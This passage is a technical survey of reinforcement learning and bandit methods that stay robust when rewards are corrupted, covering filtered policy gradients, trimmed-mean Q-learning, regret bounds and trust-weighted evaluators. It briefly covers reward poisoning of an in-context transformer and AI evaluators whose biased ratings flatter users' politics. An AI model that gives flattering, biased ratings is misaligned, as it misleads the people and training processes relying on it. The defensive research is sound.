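### Filtering outlying gradients

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an adversary sees the action and can then replace both the reward and the next state in a fraction ε of episodes. Under this corruption, no algorithm can guarantee that the gap between its policy's value and the best policy's value is smaller than ε/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor.

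They start from the natural policy gradient. In each iteration this method runs M episodes, fits the action values by linear regression, and adds a multiple of the regression weights to the policy weights. Corruption enters through the regression. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, like the true averages, ordinary least squares is enough, and the loss is at most of order

W · √(|A|κε/(1 − γ)³)

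where W limits the length of the regression weights, |A| is the number of actions, and κ measures how poorly the starting states cover those the best policy visits. The learner does not need to know ε. The bound is weak, though. With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9 and W = 10, it exceeds the largest possible loss of 10 once more than about 0.05% of episodes are corrupted, before constants.

For false rewards of any size, their Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces least squares with an outlier filter called SEVER:

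1. Fit the regression and compute each record's gradient, which is its pull on the fit.
2. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
3. Score each record by its squared distance from the average gradient in that direction.
4. If the average score is above a threshold, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, drop every record at or above it, and repeat.

In the batch of 100, where each record's gradient is its term in ĝ, the record with the false reward of −50 scores 615 and no other record scores more than 0.5. The cut-off always removes the false record, and it removes any given honest record with a probability below 0.1%. Looking for a common direction also helps when many moderate false rewards shift the gradient in the same direction.

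FPG's loss is of order ε^(1/4), provided ε is below a fixed constant. At 1% corruption, ε^(1/4) is 0.32 and √ε is 0.1, so protecting against unbounded rewards weakens the guarantee. Both results require starting states that already cover the important parts of the problem. A variant that does its own exploration has a loss of order d²ε^(1/7), which is about 52 for ten features and 1% corruption.

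Zhang's group built a neural version of FPG and tested it on six simulated robots, with 1% of episodes corrupted. The adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 64, choosing the most damaging factor for each learner. TRPO, a policy-gradient learner with no defence against corruption, failed on all six robots, while FPG did as well on corrupted data as TRPO does on clean data. When the factor was 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards.

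On the hardest robot, TRPO learned normally when the factor was at most 4, consistent with the result for bounded rewards. The filter also caught more of the false records as they grew larger. Each experiment had only three runs. The filter needs a gradient for every record, which takes a lot of memory for large networks.

### Skipping oversized updates under heavy tails

FPG's assumptions require honest rewards with finite variance. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, assume only a finite moment of order 1 + p, with p between 0 and 1. Their critic computes the usual TD update but skips it entirely if its length, before the step size, exceeds

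bₜ = (ut)^(1/(1+p))

where u limits the size of that moment for the updates. The authors call this clipping, although it discards the update instead of shortening it. The threshold grows for the same reason as in the Huber bandits. The average squared error of the values then falls as T^(−p/(1+p)).

The actor runs T critic updates under the current policy, averages the critic's weights, adds a multiple of that average to its own weights, and repeats. Reaching a loss of at most x takes on the order of x^(−4−2/p) samples, so halving the loss takes 64 times as many samples when p = 1 and 512 times as many when p = 0.4.

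The numerical tests cover only the critic. In a problem with 256 states, the noise followed a mean-centred Pareto distribution with shape 1.2. Plain TD learning often produced very large errors, even with decreasing step sizes and a limit on the weights. The modified critic, given the same states and rewards, was accurate in every run.

If false rewards keep arriving, they eventually pass this growing threshold too. With p = 1 and u = 1, the threshold is √t, so an error of 50 passes after 2,500 updates. If 1% of rewards are 50 too low from then on, the average reward appears 0.5 too low, and values with γ = 0.9 end up about 5 too low.

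### Trimmed means in Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, stop false rewards before bootstrapping can spread them. Their learner keeps every reward it has received for each pair of state and action. At each visit it computes a trimmed mean r̃ of that pair's rewards and updates

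Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r̃ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

If r̃ exceeds a threshold that shrinks as data accumulate, the learner replaces it with zero. This handles early visits, when there is too little data to trim, and the rare cases in which trimming fails.

Each reward is false with probability ε, below one half, and may then take any value. Honest rewards need only finite variance σ², and transitions between states are correct. The error in Q is of order 1/√T plus

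σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

where λ is the share of visits that go to the least-visited pair. No method can have a corruption error below order σ√ε/(1 − γ), so the two bounds differ by the factor 1/λ. In a problem with 25 states and 10 actions that factor is at least 250. For ε = 1%, σ² = 5 and γ = 0.7, the lower bound is 0.75 and the upper bound 186, ignoring constants, while no value there exceeds 33. If honest rewards contain no noise, a plain median recovers them exactly and the corruption term disappears.

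The learner needs an upper limit on ε and an estimate of λ. A second version does not need limits on the size of honest rewards. The guarantee assumes that a fixed policy collects the data and tries every action in every state, so it does not cover a learner that abandons a good action after a false reward.

The tests partly fill this gap, because the learner mostly followed its own estimates in the standard game environments. In one game, an agent has to walk to a goal without falling off a cliff, and the adversary turned 10 to 30% of the cliff penalties into large positive rewards. Plain Q-learning's training rewards could look excellent while its behaviour got worse, so Maity and Mitra judged each policy by replaying it with correct rewards. In all the environments, plain Q-learning had large errors, while the robust versions came close to the correct values.

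### Actor-critic agents trained on corrupted records

Recent tests of deep actor-critic agents mostly start from recorded data. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) then let the agents continue learning live in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. They corrupted 30% of the records and 50% of the later live episodes with random errors, on three simulated robots with five runs each. The base learner, IQL, fits its critic by squared error and trains its actor to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly. RIQL adds a Huber loss, normalised observations and a cautious combination of several critics.

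RPEX, the paper's own method, freezes the policy learned from records and trains a second one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and RPEX uses the critic's values to choose between them, with an extra penalty for actions that the critic rates below average and the proposing policy rarely chooses. The table shows scores when only rewards were corrupted, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

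| Robot | IQL, records only | IQL, after live learning | RIQL, records only | RIQL, after live learning | RIQL with RPEX, after live learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 41.9 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 49.7 | 73.6 |
| Walker2d | 77.2 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.3 | 100.5 |
| Hopper | 55.2 | 97.8 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 100.6 |

RIQL's protections helped on all three robots while the agent learned from records, but on Hopper the agent got worse once it started learning live, so a robust critic alone was not enough. The proposed explanation is that corruption leaves the policy with small probabilities on many bad actions. These hardly matter when an agent always takes its most likely action, but they waste exploration during live learning, and RIQL's policies had more of them than IQL's.

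Errors in the recorded next states did more harm than corrupted rewards. With these errors, IQL scored 0.8 on Hopper when trained only on recorded data, and RIQL scored 44.6. A wrong next state gives the learner a wrong value to bootstrap from, even if the reward is right.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, likewise report that even robust methods fail when observations, or several elements at once, are corrupted. They improved both IQL and RIQL by changing only the optimiser, to one that favours network weights around which the loss is flat. Corruption also does more damage when data are scarce, so the tests of *ADG* (2025), a method that repairs the records before learning, include runs on 10% and 1% of the usual data.

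Another approach is to train the learner on attacks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer to find the best actions from poisoned rewards, alongside a population of attackers that learn to mislead it. The transformer clearly outperformed bandit algorithms designed for contaminated rewards against such attackers, and the approach also worked in multi-step problems.

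*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is software that puts 17 algorithms from robust reinforcement learning behind one interface. The robust methods in its comparison target changes in an environment's dynamics, its observations or the meaning of a scene, and none targets corrupted training rewards.

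## Unknown corruption and the limits of any defence

Most defences with a regret bound in terms of the corruption level C need an upper limit on C. A learner can't calculate C from its log, so someone has to guess it. Even if the guess is perfect, some of the harm from corruption is unavoidable.

### The best possible regret when C is known

For linear rewards with d features, no learner can guarantee regret below the order of d√T + dC against an adversary who sees each choice before changing the reward.

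Bogunovic and colleagues prove the dC part with an example in which the adversary hides the good action. Suppose ten actions share no weights, one always returns 1 and the others always return 0. The adversary has a budget of 100 and reports 0 whenever the learner tries the good action, so its first 100 tries look like those of a bad action. Even a learner that knows this plan can only keep trying actions until one of them returns a 1. After 500 rounds, at most five actions can have had 100 tries. If the good action is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is at least an even chance that it has had fewer than 100 tries, in which case the learner has lost more than 400 in reward. With d actions and a budget of C, the loss is of order dC.

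For the d√T part, He and colleagues cite a proof that every learner loses at least d√T/(16√3) on some linear problem. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is about 36, while d√T is 1,000. Upper and lower bounds of the same order can therefore differ by a large constant factor.

An adversary who must choose the corruption before the learner draws its action can do less harm. The lower bound on regret is then of order d√T + √d·C∞, and the randomised elimination algorithm of Liu and colleagues matches it.

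### What a wrong guess costs

The confidence-weighted learner of He and colleagues uses C only to set its threshold α, so a designer who doesn't know C can substitute a guess C̄. If the true corruption is at most C̄, regret is of order d√T + dC̄. The dC̄ term stays in this bound even if every reward is correct. If the true corruption exceeds C̄, the only remaining guarantee is that regret grows no faster than T, which holds for any learner.

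Guessing C̄ = √T does not change the order of the bound, because dC̄ then equals d√T. The table shows how the bound grows with larger guesses for ten features and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Average rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 20,000.

| Guess C̄ | Share of rewards that may be off by 1 | Regret bound if C ≤ C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
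| 100 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 500 | 5% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11,000 |
| 1,900 | 19% | 20,000 |

If 5% of rewards are off by 1, C is 500, five times the guess √T = 100.

In the five-reward example, the confidence-weighted learner allowed for C = 5, exactly the size of the false reward's error, and returned to the better action A after trying B thirteen more times. With the same settings and an error of 9, it would return only after about 3,000 more tries of B. With an error of 10, it would never return. The learner can therefore recover from somewhat more corruption than it allowed for, but beyond that limit it loses 0.2 in every later round.

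### Why a fast learner cannot also be cautious

Bogunovic and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this problem. In a noiseless example, a walking app can either stay silent, for a reward of 0.25, or send a message, for a reward of 0.125. If a learner guarantees a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds of clean data, it sends at most 800 messages, because each one adds 0.125 to its regret.

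Now suppose a message is really worth 0.375, and an adversary lowers each message's reward by 0.25. The learner still sees 0.125 after every message, so it behaves as before and sends at most 800. The adversary needs a budget of only 200. The learner stays silent in at least 9,200 rounds and loses 0.125 in each, for a total loss of at least 1,150. Over a million rounds, with a clean-data guarantee of 1,000, the adversary needs a budget of 2,000 and the learner loses at least 124,000.

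In Bogunovic and colleagues' version of the argument, one action's features differ between the two cases, and a learner could detect this. The argument also works if only the hidden weights differ, as they do here.

The proof depends on how little a fast learner explores. A cautious learner would send many more messages, which would exhaust the adversary's budget but reduce the learner's reward whenever the data were clean. No learner can withstand the adversary and also avoid that loss on clean data, because it would have to behave differently in two situations that look the same.

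He and colleagues extend the result to d features. If a learner's regret on clean data never exceeds R, then in some problem its regret is proportional to T once C is of order R/d. For example, with ten actions that share no weights, a learner spreads its exploration over nine apparently worse actions. At least one of them gets no more than a ninth of the exploration, and the adversary only has to falsify that action's rewards.

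This makes their learner the best possible, up to constants and logarithms, among learners with the same clean-data regret. With C̄ = R/d, it keeps its guarantee until corruption reaches the level at which every such learner can fail. The result also explains the C² term in the regret of Bogunovic and colleagues' elimination algorithm when C is unknown. A learner with regret of order √T on clean data can have regret proportional to T when C is of order √T, so the corruption term has to grow about as fast as C².

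The proof depends on a problem in which sending no message gives no information about messages. The greedy learner in the same paper handles unknown C because its contexts vary so much that every choice gives information about all the weights.

### Running several guesses at once

A learner can avoid committing to one guess of the total corruption if the adversary must fix its changes before the learner draws an action. COBE, the algorithm in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021), runs several robust learners side by side, each with a guess twice as large as the last. It draws one at random each round, much as Lykouris and colleagues do with their layers.

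Learners with larger guesses of the corruption run less often. The guesses start near √T. The table shows how likely each learner is to run when there are 10,000 rounds and a reward can be off by at most 1.

| Guess | Chance of running in a round | Corruption it receives on average if C∞ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4% | 252 |
| 256 | 25% | 125 |
| 512 | 12.5% | 63 |
| 1,024 | 6.3% | 31 |
| … | … | … |
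| 16,384 | 0.4% | 2 |

Each learner's chance of being chosen multiplied by its guess at C∞ is about 64, so each needs to withstand only about 64 units of corruption, plus a margin for randomness. With C∞ = 500, the learners with guesses of 128 and 256 receive more corruption than that, while the others are safe.

COBE finds failing learners by comparing their total rewards, each scaled up to make up for the rounds in which that learner did not run. A learner with a small guess of the corruption level explores less, so its scaled total should be at least about as high as those of learners with larger guesses. If it is clearly lower, the guess was probably too small, and COBE drops the smallest guess and restarts the other learners.

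Wei and colleagues prove that this increases the regret bound only by logarithmic factors compared with knowing C∞. He and colleagues point out that their confidence-weighted learner can serve as the base learner, which gives regret of order d√T + dC∞. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 6,000 at C∞ = 500, the same as for a fixed guess of 500. On clean data, it falls to about 1,000.

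The weaker measure makes this possible because the adversary can't predict the learner's random draws. In the two-action example, the adversary had to falsify the reward only when the learner sent a message, which took 200 units of corruption. An adversary who can't predict those rounds has to plan a change of 0.25 for every round, which makes C∞ equal to 2,500. The learner's loss of 1,150 is then less than half the corruption. An adversary who sees each choice can also put all 500 units into the rounds of the learner with guess 512, and those rounds would otherwise receive about 63.

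Wei and colleagues' constants are too large for short runs. With a 5% chance of failure, the margin for chance is about 256 units, four times the 64 it is meant to supplement. COBE also drops a guess only if the scaled totals differ by more than 16,000, and a total cannot go much above 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. COBE would therefore never detect a bad guess in a run of this length without much smaller constants.

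Wei and colleagues also offer two base learners for linear contexts. One is too slow to run in practice and has a regret bound of order d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞. For ten features, the noise term alone is about 3 million, so the bound guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds. The other is an efficient variant of OFUL, but its corruption term is √(T·Σcₜ²), where cₜ is the change to the reward in round t. Over the same 10,000 rounds, this term is 500 if every reward is off by 0.05, the same as C∞. If 5% of rewards are off by 1, C∞ is still 500 but the term is 2,236.

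Their framework also covers multi-step problems in which the adversary corrupts transitions as well as rewards. With a limited number of states and actions, regret is of order √T + C∞, even if C∞ is unknown. An earlier bound had C∞² in place of C∞, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds once C∞ reaches 100. Contexts and actions can be corrupted too, for example when a sensor reports the wrong weather or an attacker replaces the chosen message with another.

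### Turning random contexts into a fixed set of actions

Many robust elimination methods need the same actions to be available in every round. *Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) removes this requirement when contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

Suppose half of all days are mild and half are cold, and a message helps by 0.4 on mild days and hurts by 0.6 on cold ones. Each set of weights implies a rule, such as "send on mild days only". Hanna and colleagues treat each rule as a single action, whose features are the average features of the actions it picks. With one feature for a mild-day message and one for a cold-day message, "mild days only" becomes (0.5, 0), "always send" becomes (0.5, 0.5) and "never send" becomes (0, 0). Multiplying each feature by its true weight (0.4 for mild days, −0.6 for cold) and adding the results gives these rules average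 rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and 0. A learner designed for a fixed set of actions can therefore choose among the rules.

If the learner does not know how often each context occurs, it estimates the average features from the previous batch of rounds, which adds a small error. Regret is of order d√T + d^1.5·C∞ even when C∞ is unknown. With ten features, the corruption term is about three times as large as that of COBE with confidence weights.

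### A fixed share against a fixed budget

Faulty sensors can keep producing false rewards for as long as learning continues, so the total corruption C can grow with the number of rounds T. If a share η of the rewards is false and each false reward is off by at most B, then C is at most BηT. Bogunovic and colleagues note that their guarantees cover this case with C = BηT, even if all the false rewards arrive at the start.

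But a guarantee that allows for C = √T covers a smaller share of false rewards as the run gets longer.

| Rounds | Guess √T | Share of rewards that may be off by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 (one HeartSteps user) | 14 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the learner is given η and sets its guess accordingly, the corruption term is of order dηT for errors of size 1, or dη per round. More data reduces the per-round noise term but not this one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss per round is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative once dη reaches 1, which is at 10% contamination with ten features and 2% with fifty. At 5% contamination with ten features, the bound still allows a loss of half the maximum.

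Yet some learners in earlier sections performed well at such rates. In Zhu's HeartSteps simulation, 9% of records had errors of five times the average value, and the capped learner lost nothing. At that rate, C grows each round by about 0.45 times the average reward, so with just three features dC would exceed the total reward available.

The simulation lacked the conditions that make the worst case so bad. In the hidden-action proof, the adversary falsifies every early reward of the best action and none of the others, whereas random faults are spread over all actions. If 5% of each action's rewards are off by at most 1, each action's average is off by at most 0.05. A learner that keeps separate averages and has plenty of data can then confuse only actions whose true averages are less than 0.1 apart, so it loses at most 0.1 per round, while the bound allows 0.5. If the faults lower all the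 averages equally, it loses nothing. The simulation's errors were also easy to detect, at five times the average value, and a coin flip chose the actions, so the learner could not abandon a good one.

Other tests used small corruption budgets. Bogunovic and colleagues tested the greedy learner with budgets of 50 over 5,000 rounds and 150 over 20,000. These budgets are close to √T (71 and 141) and correspond to errors of size 1 in about 1% of rounds. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a sensor that fails in 5% of rounds for as long as the app runs.

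### Corruption concentrated in certain contexts

Even when the average contamination rate is low, every reward in one context can be false, as on the icy days in the earlier example. No method can then learn the right choice for that context from the log alone. Total regret may barely reflect the problem. If 500 of 10,000 rounds fall on icy days, a learner that chooses wrongly in all 500 and perfectly in the rest has a small total regret, but a bad suggestion may do the most harm on icy days.

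*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies a related problem in which several evaluators rate each action. The evaluators may be people or AI models, and their ratings may be used to train a language model. An evaluator might rate answers to mathematics questions honestly but favour answers that flatter the user's political opinions. Each rating is the sum of the true reward, noise, and a bias that depends on the context and the action.

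A learner that does well by the average or median rating provably has regret proportional to T if the bias makes a worse action look best in some share of contexts. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since the learner settles on the action with the best ratings. An example also supports the claim that no learner can succeed from ratings alone. If two of ten evaluators prefer action A on political questions and eight prefer B, the two may be honest and the eight biased, or the other way round. The ratings are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help.

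Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that standard robust methods, including the one by He and colleagues, fail in this setting. This is consistent with the earlier guarantees, because C grows in proportion to T when most evaluators are biased in a fixed share of contexts.

Their remedy is to check the truth occasionally. The learner, CESA-LinUCB, keeps a trust model for each evaluator and repeats four steps:

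1. Estimate, from the context, the probability that each evaluator is truthful in it.
2. Choose an action by the usual optimistic rule.
3. With a small probability, audit the round by finding out whether the action was really good, and update each trust model according to whether that evaluator's rating agreed.
4. Add the ratings to a weighted ridge regression, giving more weight to evaluators the learner trusts.

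Suppose an action is worth 0.8, and two honest evaluators rate it 0.8 while eight biased ones rate it 0.2. The plain average is 0.32. If the learner assigns a trust weight of 0.9 to each honest evaluator and 0.1 to each biased one, the weighted average is 0.62.

Trusting a biased evaluator is worse than distrusting an honest one, because it keeps the learner's estimates wrong however much data it collects. Distrusting an honest evaluator only slows learning. For instance, if the learner keeps only a quarter of the honest data's weight, the regret bound doubles.

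The regret bound is of order √(Tv/p) + d√T + εT, where p is the share of rounds that the learner audits and ε is the largest bias that still counts as truthful. The VC dimension v measures how complicated the boundary between an evaluator's truthful and biased contexts may be. For a flat boundary in d = 20 features, v is 20. Over T = 5,000 rounds, the audit term √(Tv/p) is then about 1,400 if the learner audits 5% of rounds and 3,200 if it audits 1%. The d√T term adds another 1,400, so with 1% audits the bound is close to the largest possible loss of 5,000 and guarantees little.

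The simulated test used 20 features, five actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and inverted the reward in the other half, and five rated every action at about 1. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100. The regret of an ordinary LinUCB trained on the ratings kept growing at a steady rate, and a version using the median rating did worse. The trust models did not settle when the audit rate was below 1%. Performance improved steeply as the rate rose to about 5%, but little after that.

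Ghasemi and Crowley describe 80% of these evaluators as adversarial, but the five that rate everything at 1 do not change the ranking, because they add the same amount to every action's average. In half the contexts, the other five are all truthful, and the average ranks the actions correctly. In the other half, three of them lie and two are honest. If the liars report 1 minus the true reward, an action that is better by 1 gets an average rating 0.1 lower, so the plain learner fails in these contexts.

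One planned comparison is a learner that ignores the ratings and learns only from the audits. It would show how much the ratings add once a learner has audits, but the discussion of the main result does not mention it. The test also leaves out confidence weights, so only theory supports the claim about He and colleagues' method.

A wristband that misses slow walks is like an evaluator that is accurate in some contexts and wrong in others. A walking app could audit it with occasional supervised walks if the supervisor's counts are accurate. The guarantee also assumes that the boundary between each evaluator's accurate and inaccurate contexts stays fixed and is simple enough for the trust model to represent. The tests used only simulated evaluators, with a fixed mix of types, so it is unknown how well the method works with real raters or sensors.
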